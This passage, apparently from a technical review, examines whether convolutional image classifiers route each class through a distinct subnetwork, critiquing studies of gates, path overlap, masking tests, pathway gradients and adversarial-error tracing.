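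These shortcuts lose information. If one channel has a gate of 4 on one image and 0 on nine others, and a second channel has a gate of 0.4 on all ten, both average 0.4. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a gate that is strong on a few images from one that is weak on many. Counting the images on which each gate is above zero gives frequencies of 10% and 100%, but discards the strengths. Averaged gates are also not guaranteed to preserve the prediction on any of the images, because the procedure selected each image's gates jointly. A union of effective paths isn't guaranteed to preserve it either.

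### Learning one set of gates for a class

A better answer is to skip the image paths and learn gates for the class as a whole. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, attach a gate to each channel, as in Distillation Guided Routing, but use the same gates for every image. For class c, they minimise

(1/N) Σ BCE(p(x), q(x)) + γ Σ λ,

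where the first sum runs over N images and the second over all gates λ. Here p(x) is the full network's probability that image x belongs to class c, and q(x) is the gated network's. Both come from applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to the score z of class c alone, so the other class scores play no part. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Each round of training uses all 1,000 images of the class and an equal number of random images from other classes. The images from other classes stop the gated network from accepting everything. Suppose the full network gives a truck a 0.05 probability of being a dog. If the gated network also gives it 0.05, the cross-entropy for this image is 0.20. If the gated network gives it 0.9, the cross-entropy rises to 2.19. The gates therefore have to preserve some channels that help to reject other classes, which a union of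 dog paths might not include.

They train for five rounds with γ = 0.05 and select the gates with the lowest loss among those that meet a limit on density. This takes 10,000 passes through the network per class, whereas learning separate gates for 1,000 images takes 30,000, at 30 updates per image. Using many images should also weaken the dead-neuron objection, because a subnetwork that reproduces one image's output by accident is less likely to do so for 2,000.

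Unlike a union, which keeps rare channels, the objective favours channels that are common across the class. An open gate with a value of 1 adds 0.05 to the loss. A channel needed for only 1% of dog images matters for 0.5% of the balanced set, so closing it lowers the total loss unless the cross-entropy on those images rises by more than 10, which would mean the probability of "dog" falling from near 1 to about 1 in 22,000. A channel that every dog image needs is worth keeping if closing it raises their cross-entropy by just 0.1. Learned class gates can therefore drop channels that serve a small type within the class. They keep a strength for each channel, but it is a compromise across the whole class.

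Wang and colleagues extracted subnetworks from AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in this way, and described their performance as comparable to the full model's. This answers the objection that gates can't describe a class, but the 2019 paper doesn't show how small a sufficient description can be, because it doesn't give the subnetworks' densities or classification accuracy. The numbers it reports are for uses of the subnetworks, such as detecting adversarial images.

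*Extracting Local Reasoning Chains of Deep Neural Networks* describes paths with much lower density. The method learns scores for whole layers as well as for filters, and removes at least 95% of the network. It uses only a few images of a class or smaller task, so the result may depend more on which images are chosen.

### Ranking filters by class

Yu and colleagues find a class path without image paths or a search. For each filter, they multiply its average activation over the class's images by a contribution index, which is the sum of the absolute gradients of the class score across the filter's channel. They keep the filters with the largest products.

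Multiplying averages can be misleading if the contribution index is also an average over images. For example, a filter might have an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0 on one image, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of 2 on another. The product of activation and gradient is 0 on each image, so by this measure the filter contributes nothing to either, but both averages are 1, and so is their product.

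They tested the method on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. They kept 52 of the 512 filters in each of the last six convolutional layers and all the filters in the seven lower layers, reasoning that early filters serve all classes. They also set the final layer's biases to zero, without retraining the network. Each of the ten resulting networks has to classify images as belonging to its class or not.

On average, the networks accepted 98.6% of images of their own class (from 95% for cats to 100% for four classes) and 11.0% of other images (from 9.1% to 12.6%). The model shrank from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes. Keeping less than 10% of the filters caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy.

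Unlike Xie and colleagues' ablations, this test includes images of other classes, and it shows that the paths don't accept every image. But in a test set with 1,000 images of each class, a network would correctly accept 986 images and wrongly accept about 990 of the other 9,000, so about half of the images it accepted would belong to other classes. The figure of 10% also covers only the upper layers. Including the lower layers, each path keeps 1,464 of 4,224 channels, or 35%. Yu and colleagues set the density themselves by applying the same quota to every layer and class, whereas the density of a union results from merging the images' paths.

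*Neuron Shapley* (2020) ranks the filters in Inception-v3, another image classifier, by their Shapley values, which measure each filter's effect on recognizing a class and account for interactions between filters. Removing the 40 highest-ranked filters sharply reduced the network's ability to detect the class, and removing filters in this order did more damage than using other rankings. This shows that the filters are necessary for recognizing the class, whereas Yu and colleagues tested whether theirs are sufficient.

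## How class-specific the paths are

If each class has its own route through the network, the paths of two classes should share few units. Qiu et al. and Gan et al. tested this by computing the Jaccard overlap between class paths, which both groups build by union.

| Network | Classes | Units | Average overlap | Highest overlap | Average share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Ten digits | Synapses | 0.46 | 0.60 | 63% |
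| AlexNet | Ten from ImageNet | Neurons | 0.362 | 0.382 | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | Ten from ImageNet | Neurons | 0.376 | 0.409 | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Neurons | 0.612 | 0.651 | 76% |

The last column gives the share of each path's units that the other path also contains, converted from the Jaccard overlap. The Jaccard overlap understates this share because it divides the shared units by all the units in either path. For two paths of equal size with an overlap of J, the share is 2J/(1 + J). Qiu and colleagues round their LeNet average to 0.5 and take it to mean that two digits have about half of their paths in common, but at that overlap, paths of equal size share two thirds of their units. Both papers conclude that class paths are distinctive, but in all four networks two classes share more than half of their units on average.

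The conversion assumes paths of equal size, and unequal sizes can make a path look more specialised than it is. In LeNet, the digit 1 has the lowest average overlap with the other digits, at 0.35, and 5 and 8 have the highest, at 0.60. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the shapes of the digits. But a 1 also uses less ink and varies less than other digits, so its path may be smaller. If the path for 1 had 400 synapses and shared all of them with a path for 8 that had 1,000, the overlap would still be only 0.4.

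Gan and colleagues suggest that paths overlap more on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes resemble each other more than ten random ImageNet classes do. If resemblance had such a large effect, the paths for cats and dogs should overlap far more than those for cats and trucks, yet the highest overlap of any pair is only 0.04 above the average. The ResNet-18 paths may overlap more for other reasons. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many training images per class, which makes each union larger, and the network is different. Resemblance still has some effect. In CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Qiu and colleagues found that the paths for two kinds of flower overlap more than those for a flower and a vehicle.

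### Choosing a baseline

Two random sets of density d overlap by d/(2 − d), which is 0.11 for d = 0.2. Each set shares a fraction d of its units with the other, so the last column of the table is directly comparable to the density of a class path. In LeNet, the paths of all ten digits together cover 13.8% of the synapses, so no single digit's path can be denser than that. Random paths would therefore share at most 14% of their synapses, or about 28% if only half of the synapses have the positive weights that the tracing rule requires. The actual share is 63%, so the digits' paths have a large core in common.

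The chance level is less clear for Gan and colleagues' networks. A single image's path usually covers under 5% of the neurons, but a class path can be many times larger. If AlexNet's class paths covered 53% of the neurons, their overlap would equal the chance level.

A comparison with random sets can reveal a shared core, but it can't show whether the rest of a path is specific to the class. In one imaginary network, each image's path consists of 100 units that all images share and 50 that belong to its class. Two class paths then share 100 of their 200 distinct units, an overlap of 0.5. In a second imaginary network, each image's path consists of 100 shared units and five drawn at random from a pool of 500, whatever the class. With ten images per class, a class path has about 148 units, and two class paths overlap by about 0.55. The overlaps are similar, although only the first network has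 class-specific units.

Regrouping the images into mixed "classes", each with one image from each of ten real classes, distinguishes network A from network B. In network A, every mixed path contains all 600 units, so the overlap rises from 0.5 to 1. In network B, the overlap stays at 0.55. The difference in overlap between real and mixed classes measures how class-specific the paths are. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues report this test.

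Gan and colleagues also don't compare two paths for the same class from separate sets of photographs. Such a comparison would help to interpret their finding that the highest overlap between any two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is 0.44. ImageNet includes very similar classes, such as the tabby cat and the tiger cat, whose gate values Wang and colleagues found hard to tell apart. If two tabby paths from different photographs also overlapped by only 0.44, the choice of photographs would explain much of the apparent difference between classes. Gan and colleagues' finding that class paths level off at around 100 images suggests, though it doesn't show, that two tabby paths would overlap more than this.

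Work on other networks shows why the measurement matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares language-model circuits extracted from groups of text that differ in frequency. In all five models, circuits from the same group overlap more than circuits from different groups, but the gap is only 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation between repeated draws. *Seeing Through Circuits* reports that circuits in vision transformers overlap more when their classes are related in meaning. The circuit for one breed of corgi is closer to the circuit for another corgi than to the one for a revolver, and the revolver circuit is closest to those for other weapons. Even so, repeated extractions for one class share only a core of connections.

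Changes during training offer a partial control for path density in convolutional networks. Late in a ResNet's training, the weight density of Qiu and colleagues' class paths rose slightly, while the overlap in weights between classes fell. Denser paths should overlap more by chance, so density can't explain the fall. Training does seem to make the class paths more distinct, at least in which weights they use.

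A class's path can be distinctive as a combination even if none of its weights or synapses is exclusive to that class. In ResNet-50, the union of the class paths grows more slowly after about 50 ImageNet classes and ends at 22.2% of the synapses. The last 950 classes therefore add less than 0.024% of the synapses each, on average. Almost everything on the path of a class added late is probably already on the path of some earlier class.

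### Comparing single images

Xie and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for class paths, but on the paths of individual images. Using 100 correctly classified images per class, they computed the average overlap between paths of the same class and between paths of different classes. The table shows the results for α = 0.9, with the overlap expected between random paths of the same density.

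| Network and images | Density | Same class | Different classes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 17.2% | 0.676 | 0.453 | 0.09 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 0.644 | 0.380 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 0.671 | 0.320 | 0.10 |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 38.2% | 0.632 | 0.461 | 0.24 |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 65.9% | 0.709 | 0.558 | 0.49 |

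The true chance levels are somewhat higher, because density varies between layers and a path can contain only active neurons. In every network, paths are more similar between images of the same class than between images of different classes, by 0.15 to 0.35. This is good evidence that paths carry information about class, though paths from different classes still overlap a lot. On CIFAR-10, two VGG-16 paths from different classes have about 48% of their neurons in common, compared with 80% for the same class.

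The gap also depends on the threshold. In AlexNet, it shrinks from 0.17 to 0.03 when α rises to 1 and the paths widen to 64.6% of the neurons. The neurons that contribute least seem to be much the same for all classes.

Some of the difference between classes comes from the method. Relevance propagation and the effective path both start at the neuron of the predicted class, so traces for images with different predictions start at different neurons. Suppose two neurons each have a value of 1. Their weights towards "dog" are 2 and 0.1, and their weights towards "truck" are 0.1 and 2. On the same image, a trace from "dog" keeps the first neuron and a trace from "truck" keeps the second, so the two paths don't overlap even though the network's values are identical. Tracing each image from several classes would show how much of the difference this explains.

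Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, come close to such a test. Each block in a ResNet adds a correction to the values on a shortcut, so switching a block off doesn't break the network. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, and Yan and colleagues ran each of 10,000 images through all 256 on-off combinations. They worked out what each combination of blocks adds beyond its parts. Suppose the class score is 1 with blocks A and B off, 3 with only A on, 2 with only B on, and 7 with both on. Block A adds 2, block B adds 1, and the remaining 3 comes from combining them. With eight blocks, there are 255 such contributions.

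The largest contributions for each image were selected, and the selections were compared between images by Jaccard overlap. The table gives the largest gap in overlap between same-class and different-class pairs across the selection sizes tested, both for contributions to the predicted class's score and for contributions to all 1,000 scores together.

| Network | Gap, predicted class's score | Gap, all scores |
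|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.044 | 0.032 |

Shuffling the class labels almost eliminated the gap, so it isn't an artefact of sampling. Studies of class paths need this kind of control. But in ResNet-18, most of the gap also disappears when the measure no longer singles out the predicted class. The network's overall computation seems to differ less between classes than a trace from the predicted class suggests.

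The shared core is also large. When Yan and colleagues kept about 13% of the contributions to all scores, an image's selection overlapped with the selection for the whole dataset by 0.87 in ResNet-18 and 0.89 in ResNet-34. They call this soft routing because classes rely on a common set of combinations to different degrees. These differences still partly reflect an image's class. When they matched each image to the one with the most similar selection of 32 contributions to the predicted class's score, the two images belonged to the same class 24.2% of the time in ResNet-18, against 0.1% by chance.

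Their units are coarse, however. A block in ResNet-18 contains at least 64 channels in each layer, so two classes could depend on the same blocks but on different channels within them. The small gaps therefore don't rule out more class-specific paths at the level of channels.

### Early and late layers

A single overlap figure for the whole network can hide large differences between layers. For example, Yu and colleagues' class networks all keep every one of the 1,152 channels in VGG-16's first seven layers. Even if two classes had no channels in common in the last six layers, their paths would still share 1,152 of 1,776 channels, an overlap of 0.65.

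Yu and colleagues chose this design after measuring how unevenly each filter responds to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They averaged a filter's activation over the images of each class and took the standard deviation of the ten averages. This is 0 for a filter that averages 0.5 for every class, and 1.5 for one that averages 5 for cats and 0 for the other classes. After normalisation, the standard deviations were larger in the later layers, where they found that most filters respond mainly to a single class.

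They describe the resulting paths as almost exclusive. Ten paths of 52 filters need 520 filters if they share none, and each layer has only 512, so this is barely possible here and wouldn't be possible with 1,000 classes. The measurement is also of activation rather than contribution.

Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in gate values. For each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, they clustered ImageNet images by that layer's gates alone and used three scores to measure how well the clusters matched the true classes. Homogeneity is 1 if each cluster contains a single class, completeness is 1 if all images of a class fall into one cluster, and the V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two. The scores lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.8 and rise with depth.

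The scores at the lower end of this range are weak evidence of class-specificity, because random clusters can also score well above zero. If 1,000 clusters each contained 50 random images, knowing an image's cluster would narrow its class from 1,000 possibilities to about 50. The homogeneity would then be about 1 − ln 50 / ln 1,000 = 0.43. If Wang and colleagues used a similar number of clusters, the gates of the earliest layers may carry almost no information about class, and specificity may appear only in later layers.

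Class specificity has to increase somewhat with depth in any network that classifies well, because the last layers must separate the classes for the scores to differ. Showing that paths reveal more than ordinary activations would require comparing the two layer by layer. The trend fits Zhou and colleagues' ablations, in which late channels mattered greatly to some classes and little to most others. Because of this trend, a path confined to the last few layers will look more class-specific than one through the whole network.

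### Variation within a class

Paths also differ between images of the same class. In Xie and colleagues' digit network, images from different clusters of one class had no more in common than images of different digits. The same is true of their other networks:

| Network and images | Same cluster | Same class, different clusters | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.260 | 0.232 |
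| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 0.524 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.546 | 0.331 | 0.322 |

This counts against the idea of one route per class, since two dog images can have paths as different as those of a dog and a truck. But the clustering algorithm exaggerates the difference, because it is designed to put dissimilar paths into different clusters. Same-class pairs with such different paths also seem to be a minority, as they are for the digits. If the figures are averages over pairs of images, these pairs make up only about 14%, 8% and 20% of same-class pairs in the first three networks. The ImageNet figures can't all be averages of this kind, because the overlap for the whole class, 0.549, is higher than both of the averages that should combine to produce it.

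Most images of a class therefore seem to have fairly similar paths. Wang and colleagues' clusters for the bald eagle, like those for the tench, seem to follow the composition of the photographs. One cluster contained mainly close-ups of heads, and another contained a single difficult photograph of two eagles in a distant tree.

### The masking test and its control

Units that differ between classes might still be unimportant. Xie and colleagues tested this for single images by masking each image's path (setting its neurons to zero). Averaged over their five networks and four thresholds, this changed 98.9% of predictions, while the control, masking everything outside the path, changed only 3.5%.

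The control, which masks the neurons outside the path, is convincing for the narrower paths because it removes far more neurons than the main test. In the network for handwritten digits, masking a path with 12.8% of the neurons changed 95.8% of predictions, while masking the other 87.2% changed only 1.9%, so the number of masked neurons can't explain the difference. The control is weaker on ImageNet because the paths are so wide.

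However, Xie and colleagues apply each mask only to the images it came from, so their test measures the path's effect on those images, not whether different classes use separate paths. A test of separate paths would mask the path for "dog" and then classify images of trucks. If the paths are separate, the mask should not affect how the network classifies the trucks.

Masking a dog's path would probably make the network misclassify many trucks too, unless the shared neurons happen to be the least relevant ones. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a typical truck shares nearly half of its path with a typical dog, and removing the most relevant fifth of an image's own path changed almost every prediction. Removing only the neurons specific to dogs would be a fairer test of specialisation. Zhou and colleagues' ablations of single channels come closer to this. They damaged only a few classes, though these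 often shared a feature such as beds.

### Networks trained to separate their classes

Some researchers change the training so that classes have to use different parts of the network. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, start from a trained network and add a small module to every convolutional layer except the first and last. The module averages each incoming channel to a single number, passes these numbers through two small fully connected layers, and switches each filter on or off before the layer runs. The whole network then trains further with four aims:

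- It should classify images correctly.
- Each layer's list of active filters should make it possible to predict the image's class.
- Each filter's response should match how the module switches it.
- Few filters should be on.

The loss in accuracy is often small. VGG-16 drops from 71.59% to 71.51% on ImageNet, and ResNet-56 drops from 93.17% to 93.08% on CIFAR-10 with about half the computation. ResNet-18 drops more, from 69.76% to 67.62% on ImageNet.

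The most relevant result for ordinary networks comes from leaving out some of the aims. Li and colleagues counted the filters in ResNet-56 that were on for some images and off for others. With the modules but no extra aims, only 0.30% of filters varied this way. The figure was 0.24% when they added the aim of using few filters, because the network switched off most of the unnecessary filters for every image. It rose to 29% when they also required the filters to reveal the class.

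The network could use different filters for each image, but it almost never did until an extra training objective required it. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary training produces separate routes, but only if "separate" means that a class doesn't use some filters at all. A filter that is always on can still contribute much more to one class than to another, and a critical path is supposed to capture that difference. The extra objective also makes class-specific routes part of the training goal, so finding them afterwards is weak evidence about other networks.

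In the early layers, the paths are common to all classes. In the modified VGG-16, the choice of filters first separated animals from artificial objects in the seventh convolutional layer, and dog breeds from one another in the ninth. In the last convolutional layer, 60 of the 512 filters were on for every image.

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) learn a table of gates for the last convolutional layer only, with one row per class and one column per filter. In some rounds of training, the gates for the image's true class multiply the filters, and a penalty keeps most gates near zero. This encourages each filter to become useful to only one or a few classes. The other rounds use the ordinary network without gates, and so does testing, because the true class is then unknown.

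Liang and colleagues estimate the mutual information between each filter's activation and each class, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to that class. They take each filter's highest value across the classes and average these values over filters. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the score is 0.112 for the ordinary network and 0.160 for the modified one. With ten equally common classes and natural logarithms, a perfect filter would score 0.325. The late filters therefore reach about a third of the maximum in the ordinary network and about half in the modified one, so they are only partly specialised even when training directly encourages it.

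Accuracy rises slightly on CIFAR-10, from 91.69% to 91.92%, but falls from 69.76% to 67.84% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The drop may be partly because the last layer of ResNet-18 has too few filters, 512 for 1,000 classes. At the gate density that Liang and colleagues report, the gates add up to about 800, less than one full filter per class, so a network of this size has to recognise many classes by combinations of shared filters.

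Sharing units between classes may not be a defect. Sun, Ravi and Singh, in *Adaptive Activation Thresholding*, let each class score use only a limited number of units from the layer before, choosing those with the largest products of activation and weight. They report no significant loss of accuracy and deliberately allow several classes to use the same unit. In their example, a unit that detects screens supports both "TV" and "laptop", while a remote control or a keyboard tells the two apart. In a related setting, where a network learns separate subnetworks for different kinds of data, *Routing the Lottery* (2026) however describes excessive overlap as "subnetwork collapse" and checks whether it is associated with lower accuracy.

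## Using a path to explain a prediction

Wang and colleagues extract a path from a photograph as a long list of gate values. The list identifies channels only by number, so it doesn't explain the network's prediction until someone connects those channels to something visible.

### Grouping photographs by path

The easiest way to do this is to leave the channels unnamed and see which photographs have similar lists of them. Wang and colleagues, for example, clustered tench photographs this way, and one cluster showed anglers with their catch. A group of odd cases can also help someone check a dataset, because it collects the images that the network processes unusually, like the rotated tench.

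Crowd workers preferred such groupings when they were based on the path's gates rather than on activations. Four workers per class compared the top three clusters from each method. They preferred the gates in 52% of comparisons and activations in 22%, and saw no difference in the other 26%. This lead is too large to be due to chance. Even if the four workers for a class always agreed, leaving only 100 independent judgements, chance would produce a split as uneven as 52 to 22 less than once in a thousand tries.

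But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because the path covers 13 layers while the activations come from the end of the network, where much of the information about pose and layout may be gone. The Feedback Network's gates, which also cover many layers, did about as well as the path. Clustering by the activations of all 13 layers would show whether the gates add anything.

The workers also judged only whether the photographs looked alike. The cluster of anglers shows that these photographs use similar channels, but the network might be responding to the fish, the person or the riverbank. Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) give an example in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*. They traced the influence of each pixel through a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and found channels shared by six images of one class. One of these channels corresponded to the background.

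### Tracing a path back to the pixels

To find out which part of the image a path depends on, Khakzar and colleagues use a method they call pathway gradient:

1. Select a path with one of their contribution scores.
2. Freeze every neuron outside the path at its value for this image.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, through the path neurons alone.

Unlike ablation, freezing leaves every value in the network as it was, so it can't activate a dead neuron. It only keeps the frozen neurons' values constant when a pixel changes.

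Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and the network has two neurons, A = ReLU(2x₁) and B = ReLU(4x₂ − 1.99). Their values are 2 and 0.01, and the class score is A + 5B = 2.05. The ordinary gradient is 2 for the first pixel and 20 for the second. The second pixel therefore looks ten times as important, although B contributes only 0.05 to the score. If the path contains only A, B is held at 0.01 and the gradients are 2 and 0.

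Khakzar and colleagues justify the method with a proposition that if every neuron on the path is active, the network with all other neurons frozen is linear within some distance of the image. Paths selected with either of their contribution scores meet this condition whenever the cut-off is above zero, because an inactive neuron always scores zero. In a linear region the gradient is constant, so it describes each pixel's effect there exactly. They argue that in an ordinary network the gradient can change drastically between nearly identical images.

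The proposition is true, but it promises little. A ReLU network changes slope only where a neuron switches on or off. The distance to the nearest such point is the smallest value of

|z| / ‖∇z‖

over all neurons whose gradient isn't zero. Here z is a neuron's value before ReLU, and ‖∇z‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the pixels. This distance is zero only if some neuron sits exactly on its threshold, which hardly ever happens. The full network is therefore also linear in a small ball around almost every image. Freezing neurons can help only by making the ball larger, and the proposition sets no minimum size.

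In the two-pixel example, freezing B widens the linear region 400 times, because the distance is 2/2 = 1 for A and 0.01/4 = 0.0025 for B. But it is easy to construct a case where freezing does harm. Suppose a single pixel x = 1 feeds a neuron P with the value 10x and ten identical neurons with the value x − 0.1. A final neuron, whose value is the class score, subtracts the sum of the ten from P and gets 10 − 9 = 1. If x changes slightly, the changes cancel and the score stays at 1.

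The simple contribution score is 10 for P, 1 for the final neuron and 0.9 for each of the ten others, so a path of two neurons keeps P and the final neuron and freezes the rest. The class score becomes 10x − 9, and the linear region shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1. The pathway gradient is 10 for a pixel whose true gradient is zero. It is an empirical question how often real networks behave like either example, so the case for the method depends on tests of its maps.

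### Testing the pixel maps

One of these tests checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Khakzar and colleagues replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and compared the maps before and after on 1,000 ImageNet images. Some well-known methods, such as guided backpropagation, produce nearly the same map for a network with random weights, so they can't be explaining what the trained network does. Pathway gradient passed this test, but a map that depends on the weights can still highlight the wrong pixels.

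Two further tests remove pixels. In the first, Khakzar and colleagues deleted the pixels that a map ranked lowest and measured how much the network's output changed. If the map is good, the output should hardly change, because those pixels are unimportant. In the second, they deleted the pixels ranked highest, from 10% to 90% of the image, and retrained the network on the damaged images. Without retraining, the network may fail only because it wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. If the retrained network is still accurate, the deleted pixels weren't essential.

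The table gives the area under the resulting curve for both tests, where lower is better. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs. Grad-CAM is a popular method that makes a coarse map by weighting the channels of the last convolutional layer, without selecting a path.

| Test | Images | Ordinary gradient | Integrated gradients on pixels | Grad-CAM | Pathway gradient | Pathway gradient, smoothed |
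|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove lowest | CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Remove lowest | Birdsnap | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Remove lowest | ImageNet | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Remove highest, retrain | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.741 | 0.584 | 0.574 | 0.524 |
| Remove highest, retrain | Birdsnap | 0.269 | 0.242 | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.090 |

Pathway gradient equals the ordinary gradient when the path includes the whole network, so the gap between those two columns is the benefit of freezing, which is large everywhere. Scoring neurons also works much better than applying integrated gradients directly to pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is because pixels are correlated. Deleting one pixel of a dog changes almost nothing because its neighbours carry the same information, whereas a neuron responds to a group of pixels that tend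 to occur together.

Pathway gradient performs about as well as Grad-CAM. It is slightly better on three rows and slightly worse on two, though its map is much finer. The smoothed version wins or ties on every row, but the other methods' maps didn't get the same smoothing. On CIFAR-10, smoothing improved the retraining score by 0.050, five times the gap between unsmoothed pathway gradient and Grad-CAM.

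Khakzar and colleagues take the tests as evidence for the paths as well as for the maps. I would readily agree if the maps failed whenever the path was bad, but none of the eight methods they compared used a random path of active neurons. Freezing most of a network might clean up the gradient no matter which neurons remain.

### Images generated through a path

Khakzar and colleagues also studied paths by generating images. They kept VGG-16's weights fixed and adjusted an image by gradient descent to maximize the score for a class. When they used the whole network, the image showed features typical of the class, which in their example was figs. They then restricted the network to a set of neurons selected using one photograph of figs.

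When the procedure used all the neurons that were active on the photograph, it produced an image close to the photograph. When it used a path of 2% density from either contribution score, only the figs appeared. Paths from the pruning methods produced images that looked like noise, except when gate learning started with every gate at 1. This fits the dead-neuron objection well, because the paths that produced noise were the ones that had departed from the original computation.

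For a photograph of a bird, they also visualised each path's top-ranked neuron in the last convolutional layer. With both contribution scores, this neuron detected something like a bird's eye. With gate learning from 1, it detected feathers, and with the other pruning methods, it had no visible connection to the bird.

These pictures are persuasive, but they are a few examples judged by eye. The paths also consist of neurons at fixed positions, so a list of those neurons already contains information about where the figs are. Some of the resemblance to the photograph may come from that list rather than from how the network recognises figs. A path made of channels would not contain this information about position.

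### Finding the layer where two paths part

A pixel map shows where the evidence for a prediction is in an image, but not how the network uses it. Liu and colleagues designed their tool to follow the computation through the layers, and tested it with an expert whose team had won two competitions in attacking image classifiers. They used a ResNet-101 that correctly classified 96.3% of the 1,000 competition images, but only 0.9% after an attack.

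The expert chose a photograph of a panda's head that the network labelled as a guenon, a kind of monkey, after the attack. To make the comparison more representative, the expert added ten more panda photographs with the same error and extracted one datapath for the normal images and one for the altered ones. The activations on the two datapaths were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity close to 1. The similarity then dropped sharply at one layer and kept falling towards 0.

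In the layer with the drop, the channel whose activation differed most detects black patches shaped like a panda's ear. It responded to the normal images but not to the altered ones. In the next layer the expert opened, a detector of panda faces also failed, but a detector of monkey faces responded strongly to the top right corner of the altered photograph, where a dark strip runs between two brighter ones, a bit like a guenon's nose and cheeks.

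When Cao and colleagues gave the same expert an improved version of the tool two years later, the expert traced the errors several steps further back. The missing ear was traced to an earlier channel that detects boundaries between black and white, and the monkey's face to a channel for animals' eyes, which had detected an "eye" in the altered corner. The two diagnoses are compatible, but they show that the "root cause" depends on how far back someone traces the error.

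Both accounts also rely on reading activations. A direct test would be to restore the boundary channel to its normal value in the altered image and check whether the label returns to "panda". Without such a test, the failed ear detector might just be the easiest to recognise of many small changes that together produced the error.

The panda may also be an unusually clear case. VGG-16 classified the same altered photograph as a beagle with a probability of only 0.46. Its datapath didn't join that of real beagles at any obvious layer, so a second expert had to choose a layer from experience. In Cao and colleagues' larger comparison, datapaths rarely separated from those of one class and joined those of another, even when extracted with the team's own method.

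Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a tabby cat until VGG-16 labelled it "car wheel". In deeper layers, the altered image's gate values correlated less with those of the original and more with those of real car wheels. This divergence was barely visible when the target was "tiger cat", a class much closer to tabby cat.

Lyu and colleagues report a result that fits poorly with the idea that an adversarial image's path joins the path of the wrongly predicted class. They compared 400 groups of three CIFAR-10 images: an original, its adversarial version, and a normal image of the class that the network wrongly chose. The adversarial version was farther than the original from the third image, though it should have been closer if the paths had joined.

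The distance measure may explain the conflict. It combines 5,696 channels from 18 layers into one number, so disturbances in the early layers could outweigh any convergence in the last few. The tracing rule also adds 1 to every filter weight, so a large pathway doesn't necessarily contribute much to the class score. I expect a layer-by-layer comparison would be more informative.

### What a channel stands for

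The panda explanation depends on labeling one channel an ear detector. Liu and colleagues choose such labels by sliding an 8-by-8-pixel patch over an image. Their tool keeps a region bright if covering it changes the channel's activation a lot. A person then looks for what the bright regions of several images have in common.

This takes some interpretation. For the photograph of the sheepdog, four of the five most critical channels clearly detected ears, heads and similar features. The other responded to white stripes with dark edges. This made little sense until the researchers looked at more sheepdogs and noticed the white stripe between the animals' eyes. But they were looking for a feature of sheepdogs when they found this explanation, so the channel may do something more general.

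Some channels can't be given a single name because they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes such channels and a method for splitting each one into channels that respond to one concept each. Mixed channels make paths harder to compare. Suppose a channel receives input from a fur detector and a string detector, with a weight of 1 for each. The two inputs are 2 and 0 for a dog, and 0 and 2 for a violin. The channel's value is 2 for both images, so it may well be on both paths. A comparison by channels would then count it as shared, even though the two images activate it through different connections.

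The route into a channel can therefore settle what it means on a particular image. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Collect the image regions that activate a unit most.
2. For each region, multiply every input to the unit by its weight, which gives a list of contributions from the layer below.
3. Cluster these lists, so that each cluster represents one concept.
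4. Replace the unit with one subunit per cluster. A weight that clearly belongs to one cluster goes to that subunit, and the subunits share the remaining weights equally.

The subunits' weights add up to the original unit's weights, so the sum of the subunits reproduces the original unit exactly and the network's output doesn't change. In the example, one subunit would take the fur input and the other would take the strings input.

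On DINOv2, a vision transformer, a score for the similarity of a unit's top images rose from 36.2 to 64.9, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. These figures suggest that a path with synapses, like the effective path, contains information about meaning that a list of channels lacks. They don't show how common mixed channels are in a convolutional network like VGG-16, because DINOv2 is a transformer and the method so far handles only linear layers and convolutions with 1 × 1 filters.

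### Several circuits for one image

A single path also mixes everything that matters in an image. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, split it into smaller circuits, each meant to represent one concept. They start from channels whose activation on the image ranks in the top 1% across a dataset, and move forward from each one layer at a time. A channel in the next layer joins the circuit if its activation falls sharply when they set the earlier channel to zero, and if the images that most activate the two channels overlap more than average.

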